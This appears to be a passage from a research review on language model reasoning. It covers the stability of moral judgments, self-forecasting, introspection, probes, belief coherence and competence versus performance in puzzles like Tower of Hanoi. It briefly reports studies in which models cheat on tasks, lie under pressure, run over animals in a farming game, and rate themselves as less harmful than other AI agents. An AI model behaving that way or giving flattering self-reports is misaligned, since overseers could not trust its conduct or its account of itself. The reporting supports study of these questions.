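|---|---|---|
| Reveals a settled view | Usually agree | Usually agree |
| Builds a new view in each run | Often disagree | Disagree about as often |
| Applies the norm that the prompt suggests | Usually agree | Often disagree if the wordings suggest different norms |

A model may form a moral view while reasoning and still reach the same view in every run. If every line of argument leads to the same conclusion, long runs will agree, as they do on a solvable mathematics problem, and the results will look as if the model already had a settled view. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter would have to look for the judgment before the reasoning starts, either with a probe or by making the model answer many times without reasoning.

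The settled view fits familiar dilemmas best. In Madur's test, every model gave the same judgment to at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases in both modes. Decisions about whether to refuse a request seem similar. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that thinking largely rationalised a decision that four models could already make without it. Where thinking changed decisions, it mostly made a model more compliant or more cautious overall, without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

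Reblitz-Richardson provides more direct evidence that the prompt's norm matters. One sentence was added to OLMo-3's restatement, which named the norm at stake but contained no reasoning about it. This sentence produced about a third of the effect of moral reasoning, though the share could be anywhere from 18% to 64%. The rest might come from weighing the considerations, or from reasoning that keeps the norm in view for longer.

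*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) found a much larger effect in a farming game. Models steer tractors and can either drive over an animal without penalty or go around it, which usually takes a little extra fuel. When the briefing said that the crew would be scored partly on its morality, five of six reasoning models ran over fewer than 6% of the animals. Without that line, all six ran over more than 84%, although they could still reason. Removing the line also changed the models' stated goal, so the difference reflects more than the loss of a reminder. A more informative test kept the morality line and added four lines about how the tractor works. This raised the share of animals run over from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding irrelevant text of the same length made no difference.

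Rewriting the Reddit posts from a new point of view changed verdicts about three times as often as repeating the same prompt did, which also suggests that wording itself matters. But rewording most easily changed verdicts on the dilemmas where repeated runs disagreed, so many of those judgments were probably unsettled to begin with. The models were also not reasoning at length. A proper test would use several wordings of each dilemma, with short and long reasoning budgets, and run each combination many times. If long runs agreed within each wording but not between wordings, the model would have several considered judgments on the same dilemma. This would complicate both asking the model to forecast its own ethical choices and trying to predict what it would conclude on reflection.

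## Can a model predict what it would conclude after longer reasoning?

If longer reasoning can change a model's judgment about what the hospital administrator Dana should report, asking the model in advance what it would conclude could save tokens. The forecasting gap measures how far this prediction is from the model's actual conclusion after longer reasoning. But a prediction can be close for reasons that have little to do with the model's self-knowledge.

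### Forecasts on ethical dilemmas

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Me, Myself, and π*, as part of a benchmark called Introspect-Bench. They had a language model write 750 two-option dilemmas, each combining a moral conflict, such as loyalty against truth, with a relationship, a setting and a complication. They kept the 196 on which three models gave clearly different probabilities for the two options.

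The model under test reasons through each dilemma ten times and ends each run by stating its probabilities of choosing A and B. The average of these probabilities is the reasoned result. In separate calls, the model gives the two probabilities without reasoning. In one version, the experimenters ask how likely it is to choose each option. In the other, they tell the model that it will soon solve the dilemma step by step, and ask it to predict the probabilities its future self will give, focusing on its "specific biases and tendencies as an AI model".

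They score both replies by KL divergence. With $p$ for the reasoned result and $f$ for the immediate choice or the forecast,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,f) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{f(a)}.$$

This is 0 when the two distributions match. It has no upper limit and grows sharply when $f$ gives very little probability to an option that $p$ favours.

In the example that introduced the forecasting gap, the model's answers after long reasoning were 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Its immediate choice was 0.6 and 0.4, and its forecast was 0.5 and 0.5. In natural units, the two scores are

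$$0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.6} + 0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.4} \approx 0.335, \qquad 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.5} \approx 0.193.$$

By this measure too, the forecast is closer than the immediate choice.

Naphade and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5.2, using reasoned results from effort settings between none and extra high. On average, the model's forecasts diverged from the reasoned results much less than its immediate choices did. They write that this "definitively shows that models latently have access to long-term policy behavior", where a policy is the rule a model uses to pick its outputs.

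### Does a better forecast show self-knowledge?

That conclusion is too strong, as the worked example suggests. The forecast that beat the immediate choice was 50–50, which anyone could have given without reading the dilemma. KL divergence penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the immediate choice had been 0.95 for A, its score would have been 1.91, ten times worse than the 50–50 forecast's. Asking a model about an unknown future decision may simply make it hedge, which improves the score whenever its immediate choices are too extreme. To check for this, one could score a constant 50–50 forecast on the same dilemmas, as well as the immediate choices after moving each towards 50–50 by a fixed amount.

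The forecasting prompt may also make the model answer more carefully. It mentions detailed reasoning and the model's biases, which could lead the model to process more of the dilemma in the few passes it has. The model would then give a better immediate answer without predicting what it would conclude after longer reasoning. Naphade and colleagues print two versions of the prompt for the immediate choice, and only one tells the model to think carefully, so it is unclear how much more the forecasting prompt encouraged careful answers.

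Their own study of the mechanism fits this explanation fairly well. In Qwen3-32B, they found that the leanings under the two prompts diverged at layer 60, where attention from the last position was spread more widely over the text when the model was forecasting. Putting the forecasting run's attention pattern into the immediate run produced 23.9% of the shift between the two answers. They suggest that wider attention leads to "a more careful and broad analysis of the ethical dilemma". A plain request for care could have the same effect, even if the network had no representation of the later reasoning. The forecasting prompt is also longer, which gives attention more text to spread over.

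A third possibility is that GPT-5.2 knows how AI models in general tend to resolve such dilemmas. Naphade and colleagues tested this by having models predict one another. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But that result combines the dilemmas with three different tasks: predicting a particular word of the model's own reply, identifying the prompt that led to one of its texts, and guessing a secret word from its own clues. It also compares each model with the average of the others, so a model can pass even if one of them predicts it better than it predicts itself. On the dilemmas, self-prediction scored 68.7%, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.3%, apparently its average across the various models it predicted. The evidence that models have special knowledge of their own reasoned choices is therefore weak, although the forecasts may still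 be useful.

### The dispute over privileged access

Researchers disagree about whether language models have privileged access to themselves, meaning they know things about their own behaviour that an outsider with the same evidence doesn't. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) argued that some do. They trained two models on facts about the first model's behaviour, then asked both to predict properties of the first model's responses to new prompts. The first model's predictions were more accurate.

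Song and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. According to Lindsey's summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model predicts other models better the more they resemble it, and it resembles itself most. After accounting for similarity, Song and colleagues found no further advantage in self-prediction. In another experiment, reported in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), they asked models to judge whether a sentence came from a low or a high sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random token choice is. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models.

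Lindsey thinks that models do predict themselves better, because they can use their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show any awareness of how they process a prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. For introspection, it requires that a model have privileged access and also monitor the process behind its decision, so retrieving a stored fact about itself isn't enough. The distinction matters for an experiment by Naphade and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B to answer certain prompts with arbitrary labels. The model could then name the label when asked what its first word would be, but it may simply have learned to produce that label whenever the prompt appears.

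Some later results favour privileged access. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that, after training, models explained their own internal computations more accurately than other models did, including more capable ones. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer helped outside models predict its behaviour on other questions. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less. This also held for Gemma 3 models, which don't write separate reasoning they could consult.

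The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which tested twelve model configurations on nine evaluations of behaviour such as caving in to pushback, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model how often it would behave a given way in various situations. They correlated its predictions with the measured rates, and compared the predictions with others that did not depend on self-knowledge.

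| Information given | Model's prediction about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| Its own measured rates in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 for a different model given the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |

With the exact questions, the average of other models' predictions about themselves did better still, correlating at 0.35. Part of that lead may come from averaging, which reduces random error. But when Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, the answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the others, so self-knowledge can explain almost none of the correlation. Something specific to the model may remain, since predictions from the exact questions still correlated at 0.12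 with behaviour after the researchers removed the pattern common to all models.

Models consistently predicted a rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. A model's forecast that it would not decide to deceive a patient after long reasoning therefore warrants caution.

Both sides could be right, because they asked about different things. Binder and colleagues asked about the response to one prompt, and the network may already be computing features of that response when it reads the question. Blandfort and Pawar asked about a rate over many situations, which they point out no single pass contains. A forecast of longer reasoning falls between these cases, because it concerns a single prompt but the outcome may depend on text the model hasn't written yet. When Blandfort and Pawar let three leading models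 reason before predicting, two of them got better at predicting their own behavior, but they also got better at predicting AI agents in general.

Whether a model's self-knowledge is privileged doesn't affect the size of the forecasting gap. A forecast based on resemblance to other models is as useful as an equally accurate one based on introspection. The question does matter for deciding which model to ask. If Blandfort and Pawar's results extend to reasoned conclusions, asking a different model, or asking about AI agents in general, would work about as well as asking the model about itself and would avoid the flattering bias.

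### Predicting success from the first few tokens

A model's activations might contain information about how its reasoning will turn out even if the model can't state it. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a run would end in the right answer, using runs from two 8-billion-parameter models on 1,500 mathematics problems, half easy and half hard. A probe using only the first four reasoning tokens reached an AUC of 0.84. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct run higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

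David concludes that the models assess their own chances early, but a probe can get a high AUC just by recognising hard problems. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of each. A probe that only tells easy from hard has an AUC of 0.90, even though it can't tell how any particular run is going. David's AUC after four tokens was lower within each group, at 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. He also stopped every run at 512 tokens, so the probe may partly have predicted which solutions would be too long to finish.

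Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separated the two kinds of information. If $\lambda$ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both runs are on the same problem, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{all}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{same}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{different}}.$$

David had one run per problem, so $\lambda$ was zero and his result came entirely from comparisons between problems. Bulut used public data with 256 runs on each of 128 problems, from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning. A probe on the first four tokens had an AUC of 0.849 over all pairs, close to David's figure. On the 22 problems with enough successful and failed runs, its AUC for comparing runs on the same problem was 0.496, no better than guessing. A predictor that used only the success rate of the other runs on the same problem had an AUC of 0.981.

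The same explanation probably covers much of the result in *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), where a classifier predicted success with 60% to 76.4% accuracy when the model had read the question but not yet generated any tokens. Activations do seem to carry some information about individual runs, however. A probe that Bulut trained on differences between runs on the same problem reached 0.556 after 32 tokens, though a further check traced most of the signal to three problems. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that send their output through the same layers repeatedly, activations early in the reasoning could separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

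Even a reliable probe of this kind would be a researcher's forecast, not the model's. Researchers train it on finished runs labeled right or wrong, and the model may be unable to express the same information. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.15 between the confidence models stated in a proposed answer and whether they then committed to it. The probe also predicts whether the model will be right, not what it will conclude. A 30% chance of being right doesn't show which wrong answer is likely otherwise, and researchers couldn't train the probe on dilemmas that have no answer key. Probes that predict the answer itself don't need a key, but they too are researchers' measurements of the model rather than its own forecasts.

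### Should confidence change in a predictable direction?

Some conclusions are impossible to forecast accurately. If a model can't follow a long list of swaps among five cups in one pass, it can't predict which cup it would name after writing out the steps, because predicting correctly would require solving the puzzle. It can still reasonably give each cup a probability of 20%.

Probability theory supplies a test for such forecasts. Let $c_t$ be the model's confidence in a particular answer now, and $c_{t+k}$ its confidence after $k$ more steps. A coherent reasoner satisfies

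$$c_t = \mathbb{E}[\,c_{t+k} \mid \text{what it knows at } t\,],$$

so its present confidence equals the average confidence it should expect to have later. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If a model gives an answer 60% now, and further reasoning takes it to 90% half the time and to 30% the other half, the average is still 60% and the condition holds. But if answers that start at 60% end at 75% on average, the drift was predictable, and the model should have given 75% at the start.

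The usual argument for this condition concerns how beliefs should respond to new evidence. A chain of thought brings in no new evidence, and a perfect reasoner would already have drawn every conclusion, so applying the condition here requires treating the results of computation as if they were evidence. A model can also satisfy the condition without being informative, for example by assigning 50% to every yes-or-no question and never revising that probability.

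A test of whether a model can predict its later conclusions has to choose which answer to track before the reasoning starts. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked a model's confidence in its eventual answer and found that it rose at a similar rate whether the answer was right or wrong. That is a worrying sign about calibration, but it doesn't violate coherence. A model could start with 50% confidence in each of two answers, A and B, and always end certain, half the time of A and half the time of B. Its confidence in its eventual answer would then rise by 50 points in every run, while its average confidence in A would stay at 50%.

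A model can become overconfident as it reasons even if its confidence doesn't drift in a predictable direction. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes "hypothesis lock-in", in which a model first samples a guess and then writes reasoning that rarely contradicts it. Suppose a model guesses A 60% of the time and always ends up certain of its guess. Its final confidence in A is 100% in 60% of runs and 0% in the rest, so the average is still 60%, but each run ends far too confident.

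### Tests of coherence on language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations of the condition on artificial tasks, such as continuing a series of random numbers. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested it on written reasoning. Six models reasoned about future events, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate model, GPT-4o, read each step and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. He and colleagues then fitted

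$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon,$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the earlier belief and $\Delta b$ the change. The Martingale Score is the slope $\beta_1$. At a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 moves up by 0.06 more in one step than a belief that starts at 0.2.

The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt, so beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The average score was 0.037 for future events and 0.103 for contested opinions. Higher scores correlated with less accurate forecasts.

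Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings can't easily explain this. If it rated an early belief too high by chance, the next rating would usually be lower, which pushes the slope below zero. A systematic difference in style between early and late reasoning is a more serious problem. A model may open with neutral remarks and end with a firm verdict, much as R1 went through all the options on MMLU questions when its answer was already readable from its activations. The ratings would then become more extreme even though the model's own probabilities hardly changed. A check by He and colleagues also failed. Telling the models to stick to their initial views should have raised the slope, but on the conference papers it was negative for three of the six models.

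The slope also misses the simplest kind of drift. If every belief rises by 15 points, for example from 60% to 75% or from 30% to 45%, the change doesn't depend on the starting belief, so the slope is zero and the constant $\beta_0$ accounts for the whole drift.

In a small test, *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by about 3 points as it built on its own answers over several turns, while GPT-5.2's did not change significantly.

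In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) read exact probabilities from the network, so they didn't need a judge. They had two small open models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one text, with each new answer following all the earlier ones. In an example with Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, which violates the condition, and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for coherence but don't prove it. The models also didn't reason between answers, so the results show how they react to their own earlier answers but are little evidence of what they would conclude with a larger reasoning budget.

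The later, stable distribution, which Kim and colleagues call the model's "true" belief, was often worse than the immediate one. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 8B was 50% accurate using the later distribution, compared with 78% when asked each question once. Putting five independently sampled answers into the prompt removed most of the drift and restored accuracy to 78%. Training the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones also reduced the drift, but more coherent probabilities were not always better calibrated.

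## When does a failure show a lack of competence?

Llama 3.1 8B became less accurate after answering the same question repeatedly, but its weights had not changed, so it still had the knowledge behind its better score. Linguists and psychologists describe such cases by distinguishing competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what a system does under the conditions it faces.

### From Chomsky to language models

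Noam Chomsky made the distinction between competence and performance famous in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is a speaker's unconscious knowledge of grammar, and performance is what the speaker says and understands on a particular occasion. A tired listener may fail to follow a long sentence without having forgotten any grammar. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines, where a difference in scores may come from the test conditions.

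*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes such a case. Lakretz and others found that people handled sentences with nested clauses better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those in the human tests.

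Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without using the term "knowledge", which may seem to presuppose a human-like mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or badly despite having it because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models look for success without competence but hardly ever for failure despite competence. Some linguists go further and dismiss the models as records of how people use language, with no bearing on competence. Millière (2024) considers this verdict premature in *Language Models as Models of Language*.

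### Two biases

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of the capacity being tested. A system can have the capacity but fail to use it because of auxiliary factors, which lie outside that capacity. The test may require an extra skill or allow too little computation. One experimental model that reasons in hidden vectors had to identify what was too big to fit in the jars. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of computation and the right answer, "glow sticks", after more. One mechanism inside a network can also interfere with another. Small transformers trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock, formed a general method but for a time still did poorly on new sums because memorised answers interfered.

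The other bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a working strategy because people don't use it. Competence depends on how far a strategy generalises, so a network can add even if it uses an unfamiliar algorithm, as long as the algorithm is general. Looking up memorised sums doesn't count as being able to add, because it fails on new ones.

That standard leaves intermediate cases. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, discuss a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Its activations contained a usable map of the board, but later work suggested that it relied on many local rules, some of them conflicting, rather than one consistent algorithm. Such a network is more than a lookup table, but its success on ordinary games is a poor predictor of its performance on unusual ones.

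### Competence as probability

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing what models know about language. The direct way is to give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and measure the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". The other is to ask the model which word is most likely to come next. To answer well, the model must report on the grammatical pattern as well as have it, an auxiliary demand that the direct method removes.

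Hu and Levy compared prompting with direct measurement of probabilities in six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. The tasks covered word prediction, plausibility ("The archer released the arrow" against "The archer released the interview") and grammar. Direct measurement generally gave similar or better results than prompting. The less a prompt resembled a direct measurement, the less its results agreed with one. They suggest treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence, and its replies to prompts as its performance.

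Hu and Levy's proposal to measure competence by direct probabilities works for grammar because a few forward passes are enough to show a preference. It fails when a capacity needs many written steps. Suppose a model can always track a ball through a long list of swaps among five cups if it writes down each position, but can only guess without writing. It would give each cup a direct probability of about 20%. Under the proposal, the model would have no competence but perfect performance, though it clearly isn't cheating.

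An experimenter could instead measure the probability of an entire written solution. But the same solution can be written in many ways, and adding up their probabilities is impractical without sampling runs, which measures performance. A better compromise is to give the model the correct steps so far and measure the probability it assigns to the next one. This measures single steps well, but the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

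### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a group at Apple started a dispute about exactly this kind of capacity. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move $n$ discs, one moves the top $n-1$ out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the $n-1$ back on top of it. The shortest solution therefore has

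$$M_n = 2M_{n-1} + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

moves, which is 1,023 for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15.

The models had to list every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Each model was sampled 25 times per puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per sample. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five discs, but the reasoning models' accuracy fell to almost zero somewhere past seven or eight. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning and left most of their token budget unused. Putting a solution procedure in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked generalisable problem-solving abilities.

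The quickest well-known reply was Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written largely by Claude Opus. It made several objections:

- A move takes about 10 tokens to print, so 13 discs or more would not fit into 64,000 tokens. Models sometimes stopped early and stated that they were keeping the answer short.
- In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the models received a zero for not solving it.
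- Asked for a program that prints the 15-disc solution, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure.

The objection about impossible puzzles is right. The objection about room explains less of the collapse because, as Lawsen concedes, it came well below 13 discs. He argues that the models chose to stop, perhaps because they misjudged their own limits.

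Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version, which drops the impossible crossings and all Hanoi puzzles above 12 discs. They point out that with ten discs, the first wrong move typically came at around move 100, long before any limit. If a model had only stopped early, its list of moves would have been short but legal. The models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. R1 still collapsed when it always took the most probable token, so bad luck in sampling was not the cause.

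They also report that supplying a procedure did not help on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the procedure they print tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it would still have to do a long search.

### Knowing, executing and printing

A fairly constant rate of small errors would produce much of the collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability $s$, independently of the others, its chance of a flawless list for $n$ discs is

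$$P_n = s^{\,2^n-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P_{n+1} = s\,P_n^2.$$

Each extra disc roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves half of its seven-disc puzzles makes one error in about 184 moves.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens to print them | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 50% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.4% |
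| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Practically none |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically none |

This looks like a sudden breakdown, even though the model is equally reliable on every move. R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles and collapsed at nine. Always taking the most probable token would not help if that token is sometimes wrong.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation with a more controlled test. It keeps the number of discs at ten, shuffles their labels so that memorised solutions are useless, and varies only how many moves the model must list. Accuracy still collapses as the list grows, and a formula for how small errors accumulate fits the decline.

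However, a constant error rate can't fully explain these failures. At one error in 184 moves, the first mistake should come at about move 180 on average, whether the puzzle has ten discs or twelve. Shojaee and colleagues report that it comes after about 100 moves with ten discs and, for Claude, after fewer than 50 with twelve. Errors seem to become more frequent as the puzzle grows.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the model fails because it runs out of room in its answer by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight discs, so the length of a single answer was not the main obstacle. But the model had to get every move right across all the requests, so the test can't show whether it failed because it understood the puzzle poorly or because small slips accumulated.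 Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, often moving discs back and forth endlessly.

On River Crossing they got the opposite result. When they used only solvable puzzles, Gemini handled up to 100 pairs with a four-person boat, and had little trouble with the two-person boat, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed. The hard cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, where few sequences of crossings work, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models tend to fail earlier on puzzles with many interlocking constraints, such as Sudoku, than on puzzles with a familiar template, such as Hanoi.

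"Execution" covers more than one skill. *LEAD* (2026) separates choosing a move from updating the record of the puzzle afterwards. Most of the errors OpenAI's o4-mini made on Hanoi were wrong moves, while most of its errors on Checker Jumping were in the record, especially when it copied long rows of identical pieces. A model can therefore write a correct Hanoi program and still lose its place in the procedure when it works through the moves itself.

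The dispute concerns three different things. The 15-disc programs are good evidence that the models knew a procedure for Hanoi. They may have learned it from the many copies in their training data, in which case the programs don't show that the models could devise a procedure for a new puzzle. A failure to print 32,767 moves in 64,000 tokens shows only that the token limit was too small. The failures between eight and twelve discs matter most, because the models had enough tokens and apparently knew a procedure, but could not carry it out reliably in one go.

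That weakness is easier to repair than "collapse" suggests. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) breaks a task of more than a million steps, the length of Hanoi with 20 discs, into single steps. For each step, the software samples answers until one is $k$ votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, the wrong answer wins with probability

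$$\frac{1}{1+\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $k = 4$, this is about one in 96 million, and the chance of completing all 1,048,575 steps is 99%. Without voting, that chance would be practically zero. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so it doesn't hold for any step where the model usually makes the same mistake.

### Which aids are fair?

Whether such help reveals an ability or replaces it depends on which ability is in question. Millière and Rathkopf ask whether a failure comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes, or from others. Answering that requires knowing how the model works inside. An experimenter without that knowledge can first name the ability, and then count an aid as removing an obstacle only if the model still does all the work that the ability consists of. If the aid does some of that work, it supplies part of the ability.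 As a check, the experimenter can give the same aid to a system known to lack the ability. If that system then succeeds, the aid was doing the work.

Allowing more reasoning tokens passes this test for most abilities, since the model writes every token itself. It fails the test if the claim is that the model can solve a problem without writing anything down. Telling the model whether each attempt was right, or having a checker pick out the correct one, does part of the task for the model.

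Giving a model a calculator to work out which phone plan is cheaper is fair if the test is whether it knows what to add up, but not if the test is arithmetic. Similarly, running a model's Tower of Hanoi program shows that the model knows the procedure, but not that it can follow it. Shojaee and colleagues make this point when they compare tools to software in an exam on integration by hand.

Some disputes persist because the two sides disagree about what the ability includes. Webb and others found that models could solve puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did much worse. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a programming tool. Giving them the tool is fair if counting is separate from seeing the analogy, but if analogical reasoning includes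 applying the rule to an unfamiliar order, the tool supplies some of what the test was meant to measure.

It matters whether a hint changes with the question. An explanation of the answer format is the same for every question, so it can't point to a particular answer, whereas a remark that a professor favours D does. General hints that teach a method fall in between. Including the Tower of Hanoi procedure in the prompt would tell the model the method but leave the model to carry it out. This barely changed the results, which suggests that the models weren't failing for lack of that knowledge. Worked examples like Lampinen's may either explain the task or teach the skill. If examples with shallow nesting are enough for success on deep nesting, they more plausibly only explained the task.

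Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, is the hardest aid to judge because it changes the model. If a few dozen examples teach only the answer format, and the model then solves kinds of problems that weren't in the examples, it probably had the ability already. If it needs thousands of worked solutions to the same kind of problem, the training probably created the ability. Pfau and colleagues' small transformer learned to use rows of dots only after training on suitable worked solutions, so it would be odd to say it could always do so. It is especially useful here to give the same training to a model that lacks the ability, because if that model learns equally fast, the first model's success is not evidence that it had the ability before.

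### Crediting an ability that does not ordinarily show

A sceptic can reply that nobody should credit a model with a capacity it never shows under ordinary conditions. A defender can blame any failure on one more obstacle, so a claim of hidden competence may never be properly tested. People who use a model also depend on how it actually performs. A company that needs an error-free list of a thousand moves gains nothing from a model that can produce one only in ideal conditions.

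The practical point is right, and anyone deciding whether to use a model should go by tests that match the intended use. But what counts as "ordinary conditions" changes. Reasoning before answering was once a special prompting technique and is now routine. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim made without the test settings describes only one configuration. In their audit of published evaluations, just 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on. They also cite work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which changing the prompts and tools on certain tasks mattered much more than changing the model version.

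To answer the worry about endless excuses, whoever claims the competence should name the obstacle before the test, remove it with an aid that meets the criterion, and show that the model then succeeds on new cases. People already judge one another this way, for instance when they say that someone can do long division with pen and paper. Lawsen's test partly meets this standard for knowledge of the Hanoi procedure, though it needs more trials and a less familiar puzzle. No comparable evidence supports the claim that the same models, given enough room, would have listed all 32,767 moves correctly in a single run, and their errors on eight discs are good evidence that they would not.

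## Is idealised competence a fair target for prediction?

A model that makes a mistake on an eight-disc Tower of Hanoi may still know the procedure, so anyone predicting its behaviour has to decide what to predict. One option is what the model will do with the tokens it gets. Another is its idealised competence, meaning what it would do with unlimited time and memory and no random errors. Idealised competence seems the better target when people want a model's considered view, for example on a moral dilemma, but nobody can run a model without limits, so it is unclear what would make such a prediction right or wrong.

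### The case for the idealised target

The argument for predicting idealised competence is that limited resources and mistakes hide a stable capacity, which explains how the system behaves across many conditions. On this view, a prediction should aim at that capacity rather than at the result of one test.

Research on mental arithmetic gives some support to the idea that people have a stable capacity despite their mistakes. Kowalenko (2009), in *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws*, cites a study in which older participants answered sums faster than younger ones but no more accurately. He infers that understanding arithmetic is separate from working memory, the short-term store that holds information during a calculation, and that children do worse because their working memory is less efficient. The best objection is that other abilities may not involve a stable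 capacity. If a model's moral judgments change with the wording of the question, it may have no settled view that more resources would reveal.

A defender can reply that this can be tested case by case. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, suggest a test for addition. If a model has learned to add and is limited only by its memory or numerical precision, its accuracy should fall gradually as the numbers get longer. Instead, the models they tested were almost perfect up to the longest numbers in their training data, and their accuracy collapsed beyond that. Many of the six remedies they tried delayed the collapse until the numbers were longer, but none removed it.

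Small slips explain the collapse on adding longer numbers less easily than the one on Tower of Hanoi, where every extra disc doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each digit wrong 0.5% of the time would still get 90% of 20-digit answers and 82% of 40-digit answers right. So the models may never have learned a general method. But success on longer numbers also depends strongly on how a model represents the positions of the digits, so a model that is able to add could still fail because it represents those positions badly.

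There is a different objection to the claim that the capacity explains behaviour. "With unlimited memory, and other things being equal, she would add any two numbers correctly" describes conditions that no one has ever been in, and some philosophers argue that nobody can test a law with such a clause in it. Kowalenko replies that scientists often isolate a cause that never acts alone. In an example he takes from Laymon, a hundred forces act on a particle along one line. Ninety-nine are equal in strength and alternate in direction, and the last is twice as strong. A scientist who discovers them one by one gets a total that switches between one unit and zero until she includes the last force and reaches the true total. The forces she found earlier were real, even though finding them did not make her predictions more accurate.

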